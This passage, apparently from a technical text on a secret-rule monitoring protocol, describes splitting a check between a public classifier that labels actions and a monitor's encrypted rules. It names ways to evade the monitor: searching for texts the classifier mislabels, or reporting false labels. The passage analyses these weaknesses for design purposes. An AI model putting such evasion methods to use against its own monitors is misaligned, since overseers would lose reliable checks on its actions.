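One way around this is to split the check in two. A public classifier on the operator's side reads the text and labels each action, for example as "contains personal data" or "asks for a password". The labels then enter the protocol as observable outputs, and the Monitor's secret circuit applies limits, counts and orderings to them. The neural network runs at normal speed because it stays outside the encrypted calculation. But only the rule about the labels stays secret, so the operator can study the classifier and look for texts it mislabels. The operator could also report false labels, unless the classifier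 runs in sealed hardware that signs its results.
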